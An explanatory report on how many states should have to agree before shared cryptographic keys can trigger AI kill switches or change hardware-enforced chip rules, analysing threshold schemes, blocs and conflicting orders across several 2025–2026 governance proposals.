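# Choosing how many states must agree to use shared keys over AI enforcement systems when states act in blocs

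## What shared key control is and what the threshold decides

Shared key control divides authority over a machine among several parties so that none of them can operate it alone. Each party holds a share of a cryptographic key, a long secret number, and the machine acts only when enough parties use their shares together. Companies and internet operators already guard important keys this way. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would give states shares of the key to an enforcement system, meaning equipment that can stop AI systems from running or hold them to agreed rules. No group of states runs such a system yet. Anyone building one would have to decide how many states must agree before it acts. A low number could let a few allied governments switch off everyone else's computers, while a high number could let one or two governments prevent a shutdown that all the others think urgent.

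### What the states would control

The simplest enforcement system is a shutdown command, or "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) sorts these commands by the level at which they work. A command might disconnect a single chip, a whole data centre, or the network connections that an AI system uses to act on the outside world. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch and need not be the company that developed the AI. Broader switches interrupt more unrelated activity. The command can also work in reverse, as a permission that chips must keep receiving to run.

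*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks whether an AI chip is following set rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a "quorum of states" might set those rules. The same hardware could keep a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) encrypted, so that the model runs only on approved chips and whoever controls decryption controls where it can run.

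A government would not want a rival to hold such a system alone. The sole holder could shut down foreign data centres in a crisis and leave its own running, or decline to act when the dangerous system belonged to one of its own companies. A single key also gives thieves a single target, and The Indian Express (2026) reports the worry that hackers could take over a kill switch. A neutral third party would solve much of this, but Petrie and colleagues think it extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers would trust. The diplomatic record supports them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, told the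 newspaper that Beijing naturally sees a trap in any American initiative to limit a capability. A government with that suspicion will not accept a switch that Washington alone controls.

### Splitting a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a key among several parties. It starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method uses a curve instead of locks. Two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and in general m points fix a curve whose formula has powers of x up to m − 1. If the secret is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each party knows one other point on the curve, then any m parties can work out the secret together.

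Suppose five states want any three of them to be able to recover the secret number 11. Someone picks two random numbers, here 4 and 3, and forms the curve q(x) = 11 + 4x + 3x². All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. State 1 receives q(1) = 18, which leaves 1. The other four shares come out the same way:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
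| Share | 1 | 14 | 16 | 7 | 4 |

When states 1, 2 and 3 meet, they multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and add the results. These multipliers come from the standard formula for drawing a parabola through three points. The sum is 3 − 42 + 16 = −23, which is 11 modulo 17. States 3, 4 and 5 would use the multipliers 10, −15 and 6 and get 160 − 105 + 24 = 79, which is also 11 modulo 17.

With only their own shares, States 1 and 2 can compute 3 − 42 = −39. They know that the secret is the third share minus 39, but the third share is equally likely to be any of the 17 possible values, and each value gives a different secret. They therefore know no more about the secret than an outsider does. Real systems replace 17 with a prime number dozens of digits long, so guessing the secret is hopeless too.

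Shamir's method also lets the parties replace all the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new curve through the same starting height. A thief who stole one share before the replacement and another after it cannot combine them, because they lie on different curves.

### From a shared secret to a shared signature

For states, the weakness is that once three of them combine their shares, the whole secret exists somewhere, and anyone who has seen it can use it again alone. In Shamir's own example, a company wants three executives to approve every cheque. A machine reads three cards, makes a temporary copy of the company's signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. The company can trust its own machine, but five governments would have to agree on whose machine to use and then trust that it had kept nothing.

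Threshold signatures avoid the problem because nobody ever assembles the key. A digital signature is a number that a signer computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and a signature on one message fails the check on any other. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, set out a version in which each signer holds a Shamir share of the private key and keeps it. Signing takes two rounds:

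1. Each signer generates random numbers for one-time use and publishes a commitment to them, which fixes the numbers without revealing them.
2. A coordinator sends every signer the message and all the commitments. Each signer multiplies its key share by the same kind of multiplier as the 3, −3 and 1 above and by a number that depends on the message, adds its one-time numbers as a mask, and sends back the result.

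The coordinator adds up the results. The sum is an ordinary signature, which a machine checks as if one signer had made it. An incomplete set of results does not produce a valid signature. A signed order to stop one data centre cannot be used to stop another. For any further action, the states have to sign again, and each can reconsider.

Threshold signatures are clearly the better tool for an enforcement system. Anyone can copy a signed order, so each order should carry a date or serial number to prevent its reuse. The states must also decide how to create the key. Connolly and colleagues mention two ways, a trusted dealer who makes the key and hands out the shares, or a joint procedure among the signers. A dealer knows the entire key, so rival states would presumably insist on the joint procedure. The shares are still Shamir shares, so if three of five governments secretly pool theirs,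 they can rebuild the key and act without any further signing round. Threshold signatures therefore protect states against a partner who cooperates once and then acts alone, but not against a group that is large enough to act and wants to misuse the system.

### Threshold, blocking number, safety and liveness

A key-holder is a state or other party that holds one share of control. An m-of-n threshold lets any m of the n key-holders act together, but no fewer. The blocking number is the smallest number of key-holders whose refusal stops an action, and it equals n − m + 1. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, the blocking number is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3, because two refusals still leave the three signers needed, while a third leaves too few. The blocking number falls to 2 under a 4-of-5 threshold and to 1 under 5-of-5, which gives every key-holder a veto.

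The threshold and the blocking number always add up to one more than the total number of key-holders. If that total is fixed, raising the threshold makes it easier to block action. Adding key-holders can raise both numbers (at 5-of-9, it takes five to act and five to block), provided that the new key-holders decide independently.

A good threshold should give a system two properties that computer scientists call safety and liveness. A system has safety if only coalitions that should control it can use it. Without safety, the system is open to wrongful use, in which a coalition reaches the threshold and disables the system or turns it against others. A system has liveness if a justified action, such as a shutdown, goes through even when some key-holders refuse or are absent. Without liveness, there can be wrongful refusal, in which too few key-holders sign and the justified action does not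 happen. Shamir recommended m-of-n schemes in which n = 2m − 1, such as 3-of-5, which keeps working after the loss of any two shares and stays secure after the theft of any two.

Liveness also depends on the signing procedure. In the FROST protocol, a signer picked by the coordinator can stall a session by refusing to answer or by returning a malformed result. Connolly and colleagues show how to trace a malformed result to its sender. A signer who refuses sends nothing, so the coordinator has to notice the missing response and start again with someone else. Restarting causes some delay, but it works as long as m willing signers remain.

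All these counts treat the key-holders as independent. A bloc is a group of key-holders that sign or refuse together because of alliance, dependence or payment. If three of the five form a bloc, they can act alone and block anything the other two want, so the other two shares have no effect. The mathematics cannot detect a bloc, because a client state's signature looks the same as an independent state's.

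Designers can give key-holders unequal weight. The full list of coalitions able to act is called the access structure, and the simplest kind is an m-of-n threshold. Shamir showed that a company could give its president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, with a threshold of three. The president can then sign alone, and a vice-president needs one other person. *Generalized Secret Sharing using Permutation Ordered Binary System* (Binu and Sreekumar, 2014) gives a proof, credited to Benaloh and Leichter, that no such weighting can produce some access structures. Suppose A and B may act together, and so may C and D, but no pair with one member from each may. The heavier member of each permitted pair must hold at least half the threshold, so those two members can reach it together even though the rule forbids them to act. Other constructions can handle this list, for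 example by splitting the secret afresh for each permitted coalition, but the number of shares can grow very quickly.

### A key compared with a vote

When an international body votes, governments still have to carry out the decision, and the losing side can dispute its meaning, delay or ignore it. A signed command goes straight to the machine, which checks the signature and acts. The machine cannot check whether the emergency was real or whether someone bribed a signer. No court reviews the command first, and nothing delays it unless the designers built a waiting period into the rule that the machine applies.

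Many voting rules count only the votes that members cast, so a member can abstain and let a proposal pass. An m-of-n threshold requires m signatures from the full set of n keys, so a government that has not decided has the same effect as one that refuses to sign.

Petrie and colleagues see automatic enforcement as an advantage, since it could bind powerful states that can resist ordinary punishment. But it also makes a wrong threshold more harmful than it would be in a voting rule, because others have no later chance to correct the mistake. All this assumes that the hardware works as intended. A state that can open the enclosure, or run its models on other chips, can again choose whether to comply, as it could after a vote. Petrie and colleagues accept that enclosures able to withstand a determined state still need a good deal of research.

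### A working example: the root key of the internet's naming system

The domain name system turns names, such as website names, into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that a computer can check that an address is genuine. The chain of signatures ends at one key for the root, the top of the system. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages this key under a contract with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) specifies who must be present when PTI uses the key.

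The key sits inside a tamper-resistant device in a guarded facility. To switch the device on, three of seven "crypto officers" must insert their credentials one after another, and enough of them to meet the threshold must stay while it is active. The officers come from separate organisations with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Every officer's card that needs a PIN uses 11223344, which suggests that the system relies far more on the officers' physical presence than on their secrecy. IANA's *KSK Key Management Procedure* also assigns roles to a ceremony administrator, safe controllers, a system administrator and several witnesses. The ceremonies are usually held four times a year, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, and a typical one signs the working keys for a three-month period.

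Recovery has its own threshold. PTI keeps encrypted backups of the root key, and the key that unlocks them is split into seven shares, any five of which are enough. Independent members of the internet community hold the shares, and each must prove once a year that they still have their share. IANA requires written procedures for losing shares, including more than four, and for a ceremony that too few people can attend.

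The blocking number is therefore five for routine signing and three for recovery. The policy gives no reason for the difference, but the difference makes sense. Routine signing must happen regularly because no signature may be valid for more than 21 days, and the policy lets the key sign little except the root's own list of keys. Five recovery holders with a stolen backup could obtain the root key, so it is prudent to require more holders for recovery than for signing.

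The example shows that a threshold among independent people can work for years when the task is predictable. It is weaker evidence that one would work among rival states, because the officers have no obvious reason to want the naming system to fail, and one operator runs both the building and the device that holds the whole key. PTI also needs to be able to hold a ceremony with no less than 30 days' notice, while an order to halt a dangerous AI system might have to go out within minutes.

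### Where matters stand in late 2026

Public debate in 2026 has been mostly about national kill switches and who may use them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that it was still in committee in mid-September. According to The Indian Express, the bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, and California's governor set up an expert panel on 18 September to study kill switches for the state. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The most important step between governments is a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose creation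 Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to produce a way for the two countries to notify each other of incidents, but not comprehensive governance. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Both the incident channel and the military agreement would leave each government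 in sole control of its own systems, without giving a rival a share of the key.

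## Thresholds written into current AI proposals

Proposals for shared control over AI differ widely in how many states must agree. Some let one state act alone, and others require every state to sign. Most have several thresholds, because their designers fear the misuse of some powers more than of others. Some thresholds apply to keys, and others to votes in a council.

### Unanimous changes to chip rules

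*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) contains the most detailed rule for keys. It builds on FlexHEG, a design proposed by Petrie and colleagues that adds a second processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to an AI chip. During assembly, the manufacturer would load the second processor with the public keys of a few "approvers", major states or groups of states. The processor would accept new rules for the AI chip only if every approver had signed them. The threshold is therefore n-of-n, and the blocking number is 1.

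Aarne and Petrie want unanimity so that new rules reflect wide agreement about a danger and no group of governments can use the chips for its own political ends. They accept that the approver most willing to take risks would set the level of caution for everyone, because it could veto any stricter rule. Negotiations would also slow down as the number of approvers grew, which could matter a great deal when the technology changes quickly. They therefore assume a small group of approvers. Smaller states would then have little reason to join, so they suggest that a bloc of such states could act as one approver. The bloc would need its own voting rule, which they don't specify. If a bloc of 20 states decided by majority, ten of them could withhold its signature and stop a new rule for the whole world.

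Each set of rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, and a device without valid rules would lock down. This would force owners to install the latest rules. Otherwise, a state could delay installing a stricter rule until its rivals had installed it, and then be the only one able to break it. But if every renewal needed every signature, any approver could threaten to stop all the chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority of approvers extend the current rules when they cannot all agree on new ones.

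Even a majority can be a very small group. With three approvers, two could refuse an extension and, as Aarne and Petrie put it, "hold the system hostage" while they made demands of the third. A lower threshold creates a different problem. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly sign an extension of the old ones and keep using them in some of its data centres. With three approvers, the choice looks like this:

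| Signatures needed to extend the rules | States that could secretly extend the old rules | States that could block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Any protection against secret extensions therefore makes hostage-taking easier.

The pair's threat may be stronger than Aarne and Petrie suggest. If signers can keep an extension secret, two states could extend the rules for their own devices and let the third state's devices lock. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips report remotely which rules they are running. They also suggest keeping each approver's key inside a processor that numbers everything it signs, so that it cannot sign two conflicting versions. Both measures would make cheating harder, but neither would require the pair to share an extension with the third state.

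A veto is most dangerous when held by a state that has evaded the restrictions on its own chips. That state could refuse to sign any change, leaving the others bound by rules it could ignore. A majority could extend the old rules to keep its chips running, but it would need the cheating state's signature to install a fix or to loosen the rules for itself. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make the agreement unacceptable to many important states.

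### Why major states would insist on a veto

The main alternative that Aarne and Petrie consider is a voting rule, under which k of n votes would be enough to change the rules. Their k is the m of an m-of-n threshold. States could hold different numbers of votes, and some large multinational companies might have enough leverage to bargain for a vote. However, the other members could collude against a major state, for example by passing a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mostly by that state. Their motive might be a political quarrel or a wish to force the leading AI developer to share its technology. Each major state would therefore bargain for enough votes to block changes by itself, which would in effect make it an approver.

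Aarne and Petrie put that number at n − k votes, one short of the n − k + 1 needed to block a change. If a change needs seven of ten votes, a state needs four to veto it, because a state with three leaves the others with enough to pass it.

Under the correct formula, giving more states a veto also quickly pushes a voting rule towards unanimity. With ten votes and a threshold of seven, at most two states can each hold the four votes needed for a veto. Giving three states a veto requires a threshold of at least eight. Giving five major powers a veto requires at least nine, so the rule would work much like the unanimous one.

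Aarne and Petrie see an advantage in letting a supermajority overrule one state, since it could stop that state from gaining too much power. They suggest that governments might accept the risk if each was sufficiently unsure whether it would be the one overruled. The United States and China have little reason to be unsure, because they lead the field.

### A licence that any one state can sign

FlexHEG devices might also need an operating licence, a signed permission for one particular device. If only the local government could issue licences, it could easily abuse that power over individual users. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. With five such states, a device would stop only if all five refused to license it. The rule for shutdowns is therefore 5-of-5 with a blocking number of 1, since any one state could keep the device running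 by signing a licence.

The rule protects strongly against wrongful shutdown but offers almost no protection against a dangerous project that a major state wants to continue. That state could license its own machines, or a client's, even if the other four objected. Aarne and Petrie hope licences could help when a government claims to have lost chips, because denying licences to the missing chips would reassure its rivals. Under the any-one rule, however, a government that had hidden the chips could license them itself. The rule would work best against criminals and others whom no major state wants to protect.

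### Votes and keys in a joint AGI project

Weighted votes and shared keys both appear in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The paper describes a project modelled on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. Forethought expects many of the proposal's details to be wrong and offers them to give others something concrete to criticise.

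The project would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Voting power would depend on ownership. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% in total. Another 10% would go to countries that kept to the project's limits on AI training, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy shares but not vote. Forethought gives the United States a majority because it assumes that the project would fail without American participation and that the US government would accept nothing less.

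Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States has alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. The United States could block any major decision, because everyone else has 48% of the votes. Any four founders could also block one, because only five would remain. The other founders have this power only because six founders must agree, since their combined 15% of the votes is less than half of what they would need to block a decision by votes alone.

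Forethought's draft treaty for the project leaves out the headcount. It requires only two-thirds of the vote share for a major decision, so the eight other founders could not block one that the United States and enough later members supported. At the start, the United States might be able to pass one alone, because Forethought does not specify whether unsold shares count towards the total. If they do not, and later members have not bought any yet, the voting shares add up to 77%, and the American 52% is 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds. The headcount is the project's main constraint on the United States, so a final treaty would have to include it.

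The project would encrypt its model weights and give each founder an equal share of a separate key, so that decrypting the weights would require the agreement of six founders. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the proposal, suggests Shamir's method in a footnote. The aim is to stop the United States from seizing the data centres, half of which would be on American soil, and carrying on alone after the project had created AGI. The United States would be one of nine key-holders, so it would need five partners to decrypt the weights, and six other founders could decrypt them without it. However, the project has to decrypt a model to run it, so a government that seized a working data centre could still copy the weights unless the hardware kept them out of reach during use.

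Forethought also wants the leaders of all the founding members to have access to kill switches on the project's data centres. It does not say explicitly whether one founder could use them alone, but details of the proposal suggest that one could. The switches are meant to guard against an American takeover, which they could not do if all nine founders had to agree, since the United States would refuse. Forethought also specifies that two-thirds of the founders must agree to decrypt the weights, but sets no threshold for the switches. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the idea and offers a milder one, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own at any time.

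The most likely reading is therefore a 1-of-9 threshold with a blocking number of 9. Any of the nine governments, or anyone who stole one government's access codes, could halt the whole project. The draft treaty does not mention kill switches, and it lists enforcement among the major decisions that need two-thirds of the votes. If a shutdown counted as enforcement, the United States could block it with its 52% of the votes, and the switches would not work as Forethought intends.

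### From a fifteen-seat council to a two-state council

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the creation of AI far more capable than people, published two quite different designs in 2025. In both, governments would vote on matters such as inspections and limits on AI training and enforce the results themselves, rather than hold keys.

The earlier design, a draft treaty, has a council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the treaty's members elect the other ten with a fair spread across regions. Each council member has one vote and none has a veto. Appointing or recalling the head of the technical staff takes a two-thirds majority, and all other decisions take a simple majority. The council needs two-thirds of its members, or ten, for a quorum.

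When all 15 members vote, an ordinary decision needs eight votes to pass. Six members can still block it by staying away, because the remaining nine fall short of the quorum of ten. The five permanent members would need only one elected member to do this, which nearly gives them a collective veto that the treaty does not grant. Low attendance can also let a minority pass a decision, because six votes are a majority when only ten members attend. The draft explicitly applies this count to technical changes, such as a new limit on training. For these, it counts only members who are present and voting, so abstentions could reduce the number of votes needed below six.

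*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the later design, in which the council begins with only the United States and China. All proactive decisions need consensus, and each government can veto the technical body that runs the system day to day. The threshold is therefore 2-of-2, and the blocking number is 1. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement is viable without both countries, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to approve a change. They expect other powerful states may join the council, but under the consensus rule each new member would also have a veto, which would remove much of that flexibility.

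Either government could also stop individual projects. Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary*, both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve AI training above a certain scale. A single refusal therefore has opposite effects, blocking a new restriction in one part of the agreement and a large training run in another.

Both designs let the head of the technical body change some limits immediately when waiting would create a security risk. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Under the earlier draft, as few as six votes could keep an emergency limit in force, while under the later agreement either Washington or Beijing can end it. If the two governments judged a sudden danger differently, the change of council would matter more than any other difference between the designs.

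The later agreement provides one way around the vetoes. According to MIRI, a signatory with credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, make a narrow cyber or military attack on the facility. The council would afterwards review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. The threshold for a forcible shutdown is thus one state, provided it has the means. If the attacker sat on the council, it could presumably use the consensus rule to block a finding against itself.

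### An off-switch for a minority of states

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would let a minority of states order a shutdown together. A new international organisation would concentrate most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few sites, and its member states would control remote off-switches. About 30% of the members could trigger the switches, although the proposal leaves open a higher threshold, possibly above half. With ten members and a 30% threshold, three could order a shutdown, and eight would have to refuse to prevent one.

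The low threshold should make it very hard for a coalition to shield a dangerous project by refusing to act. In the author's view, it should also be high enough to keep a handful of states from abusing the switch. Whether it is high enough depends on the organisation's size. In a body of 30 members, nine would have to agree, but in a body of ten, three allies would be enough. The organisation could also punish violations by restricting a state's access to AI models and chips. Harsher penalties would need broader agreement, but the proposal gives no thresholds for them.

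Disabling a device requires the agreement of every licensing state under the FlexHEG licence, but only three members in ten under the Multi-Sovereign strategy. Aarne and Petrie worry most about governments that abuse a shutdown power, while the Multi-Sovereign strategy gives more weight to the risk that governments will protect a dangerous project. Neither proposal estimates how likely each failure is, so both thresholds rest on a judgement about which would be worse.

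With five approvers or licensing states under FlexHEG, and ten members under the Multi-Sovereign strategy, the rules compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who holds keys or votes | What they decide | Threshold | Blocking number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | Five approvers | New chip rules | 5 | 1 |
| FlexHEG | Five approvers | Extending current rules | 3 | 3 |
| FlexHEG, voting version | Members with n votes in total | New chip rules | k votes | n − k + 1 votes |
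| FlexHEG licence | Five major states | Keeping a device running | 1 | 5 |
| Joint AGI project | Voting countries and nine founders | Major decisions | Two-thirds of votes and 6 founders | The United States alone, any 4 founders, or more than a third of votes |
| Joint AGI project, draft treaty | Voting countries | Major decisions | Two-thirds of votes | More than a third of votes |
| Joint AGI project | Nine founders | Decrypting model weights | 6 | 4 |
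| Joint AGI project | Nine founders | Firing the kill switch | Probably 1 | Probably 9 |
| MIRI's earlier treaty | 15 council members | Ordinary decisions | 8 if all vote, 6 at the minimum quorum | 8 if all vote, 6 by staying away |
| MIRI's later agreement | The United States and China | Proactive council decisions | 2 | 1 |
| Multi-Sovereign strategy | Ten member states | Remote shutdown | 3 | 8 |

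## Which thresholds are workable once blocs are counted

Raising m in an m-of-n threshold protects more against misuse but less against refusal to sign. Blocs make this trade-off harder because several key-holders can misuse the system or refuse to sign together. Sometimes this leaves no workable threshold.

### The basic condition

Let a be the number of key-holders in the largest coalition that might misuse the system, and let b be the number in the largest coalition that might wrongly refuse to sign. For safety, the potential misusers must fall short of the threshold m, so m must be at least a + 1. For liveness, the n − b key-holders who remain after a refusal must be able to reach the threshold, so m can be at most n − b. Some m meets both requirements only if a + 1 is at most n − b, that is, if a + b is less than n.

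Suppose there are nine key-holders, of whom at most three might misuse the system together and at most two might refuse together. The threshold must then be at least 4 and at most 7, which gives four workable choices. In general, if there are n key-holders, of whom at most a might misuse the system together and at most b might refuse together, there are n − a − b workable thresholds. Each extra member of either coalition removes one. A designer who fears misuse and refusal equally assumes a = b and needs at least 2a + 1 key-holders. With exactly that many, the only workable threshold is a + 1. This is the scheme Shamir recommends, in which n = 2m − 1 and m is the threshold.

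The hard part is deciding whom to count. The number a should include everyone who might sign the same wrongful order, including an alliance's clients, governments it has bribed and states whose keys it has stolen. The number b should include governments that would shield a dangerous project, those that honestly doubt the evidence and those that nobody can reach in time. If a shutdown order has to go out within minutes, b could be large simply because many governments can't be reached. A state can also belong in both counts. For example, an ally of the United States might help it switch off a rival's data centres but refuse to switch off an American one.

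Adding key-holders does not necessarily help. *Swiper* (Tonkikh and Freitas, 2023) describes a similar problem in blockchains, the Sybil attack, in which one user registers many times and so exceeds the number of corrupt participants the system can tolerate. A great power that obtains keys for its client states does much the same with real governments. Suppose that nine states use a 5-of-9 threshold and the largest bloc has four members, which might misuse the system or refuse to sign, so a and b are both 4. The threshold works because a + b is less than 9. If a client of that bloc then receives a tenth key, n rises by one but a + b rises by two, to 10, so no threshold works any more.

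### Nine states in two blocs

The nine founders in the joint AGI project proposed by Forethought show what a bloc does to a real design. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the supply of advanced chips. If each group signs or refuses as one, the possible thresholds work out as follows:

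| Threshold | Five Eyes states alone | Chip-supply states alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4-of-9 | Can act, cannot block | Can act, cannot block |
| 5-of-9 | Can act and block | Can neither act nor block |
| 6-of-9 or higher | Cannot act, can block | Cannot act, can block |

A 5-of-9 threshold would give the Five Eyes states complete control, even though it looks like majority rule. At 6-of-9, the bloc would need one more signature, which is a real restriction, but the other four states could block any use of the keys by refusing together.

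The threshold must be at least 6 for safety against the five and at most 5 for liveness when the four refuse, so no threshold works. The sizes of the two coalitions add up to nine, the number of key-holders, but the basic condition requires a sum of at most eight.

When two blocs together include all the key-holders, whatever their sizes, either one bloc can use the keys without the other or both must agree. No threshold or more elaborate rule can avoid this choice, which is also why MIRI's council of the United States and China cannot protect against both misuse and refusal by either country.

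Adding states helps only if they belong to neither bloc. With a tenth, independent key-holder, the five members of Five Eyes could not reach a threshold of 6 alone, and if the four refused, the five and the newcomer could still sign. The five could still block an order by refusing. An eleventh key-holder, also independent, would prevent this, because the four and the two independents would make six. But the Five Eyes states would need to win over only one of the two independents to take control, so both would come under heavy pressure.

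It is uncertain whether the nine would divide this way. Forethought chose the Five Eyes countries partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. These ties make it more plausible that they would act together, but countries that share intelligence would not necessarily sign every order together. The other four are chip-supply countries, which Forethought suggests could threaten to withhold processors and manufacturing equipment to bring Washington into the project. If they could coordinate that threat, they could also organise a joint refusal.

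The same proposal could also divide the founders differently. Forethought wants a group of democracies to form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, so that they can bargain better and act as a stronger check on American power. If all eight other founders stayed together afterwards, they could meet the proposed 6-of-9 threshold without the United States, which a bloc of five could not do. Only unanimity would prevent the eight from acting alone, and it would give every founder a veto.

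Blocs also weaken one of Forethought's arguments for a coalition of democracies, which is that the median leader of such a group is much less likely to want authoritarian power than one leader picked at random. This is reasonable if the leaders decide separately. But if five of nine governments follow Washington, the median position is Washington's, and the group loses its advantage over a single leader.

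### Two conflicting orders

The basic condition stops a coalition from acting alone, but it does not stop key-holders from approving two contradictory orders. Suppose nine states with a 5-of-9 threshold are setting a new limit on AI training. Five sign a strict limit, and five sign a loose one. The two groups must share at least one member, but they may share only one, and both orders are valid if that state signs both. It could then send the strict order to foreign data centres and the loose one to its own. A serial number would not be enough to expose this, because both orders could carry the same number and each data centre might see only one order.

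Two groups of m signers contain 2m signatures. There are only n key-holders, so at least 2m − n of them must belong to both groups. If d key-holders might sign conflicting orders, 2m − n must be greater than d so that the overlap contains at least one honest state, which will refuse to sign the second order.

The same reasoning applies to orders with different thresholds, where the overlap is at least the sum of the thresholds minus n. In Aarne and Petrie's example, all three approvers must sign new chip rules, but any two can extend the old ones. The overlap is 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so two approvers would have to sign both documents to cheat the third.

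Liveness requires m to be at most n − b, so the threshold can guarantee an overlap of at most n − 2b. A workable threshold therefore exists only if n is greater than 2b + d. If any f key-holders might either refuse or sign twice, b and d both equal f, and n must be greater than 3f.

Computer scientists call this the limit for "Byzantine" failures, in which a participant may break the rules in any way, including by lying. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, applied it to servers that store copies of the same data. A quorum is a group of servers large enough to complete an operation. A reader may consult a different quorum from the one that stored the newest version, so the two must share at least one honest server that has that version.

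Malkhi and Reiter assume that messages can take any length of time. A client reading data from n servers, up to f of them faulty, cannot tell a silent server from a slow one, so it has to proceed with n − f replies. The f servers that have not replied may all be working correctly, while f of those that did reply may be sending false data or withholding the new version. The system therefore has to allow for f missing replies as well as f faulty ones.

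With digital signatures, n only has to be greater than 3f, because a faulty server can hide a signed record but cannot alter it without detection. For unsigned data, Malkhi and Reiter require n to be greater than 4f. They also use the overlap between quorums to protect against a dishonest user who sends different values to different servers. Any two quorums share at least one honest server, which backs only one value per timestamp, so the servers cannot accept both values under the same timestamp. Signed orders to chips need the same protection against a government that signs two conflicting orders.

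The extra protection needs noticeably more key-holders. In this table, any f of them might misuse the system or refuse to sign, and the last two columns assume that they might also sign conflicting orders:

| f | Fewest key-holders without double signing | Threshold | Fewest key-holders with double signing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
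| 4 | 9 | 5 | 13 | 9 |

The smallest threshold that prevents conflicting orders is (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up. With nine key-holders and f = 2, the smallest threshold is 6, and 7 also works. With f = 3, at least ten key-holders are needed.

Forethought's 6-of-9 threshold would not stop a dishonest bloc of five from issuing conflicting orders. The Five Eyes states could sign one order with Germany and a contradictory one with Japan, without either partner knowing about the other's order. At 7 of 9, the five could still recruit the Netherlands and Germany for one order and Japan and South Korea for the other. Preventing this would require a threshold of 8, which would let any two states block an order by refusing to sign.

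A system doesn't need this condition if its commands can only stop a machine, because a second group signing the same command does no additional harm. The condition matters when key-holders can issue competing rules, or when some can order a restart while others order a stop.

### Listing coalitions instead of counting them

A threshold based only on the number of states gives every coalition of the same size the same power. If it is high enough to prevent five close allies from using the keys on their own, it also prevents five governments that agree on almost nothing else from doing so, even though their agreement would be far better evidence that an order was justified.

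Designers can distinguish between coalitions by listing those whose cheating the system must tolerate. Smith (1998) calls this list an adversary structure in *Quantum secret sharing for general access structures*. If a coalition is on the list, so is every smaller group within it. Malkhi and Reiter use the same idea for servers that tend to fail together, for example because they are close to each other, belong to the same organisation or run the same software. Allied governments pose the same problem because they may act together.

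The designer of an enforcement system can list the coalitions that might misuse the keys and, separately, those that might wrongly refuse to use them. Some access structure can guard against every coalition on both lists if and only if no coalition on the first list combines with one on the second to include every key-holder.

The condition is necessary because, if two such coalitions together included every key-holder and one refused, everyone left would belong to the other and might misuse the keys. Liveness would then require letting them act, while safety would require preventing it.

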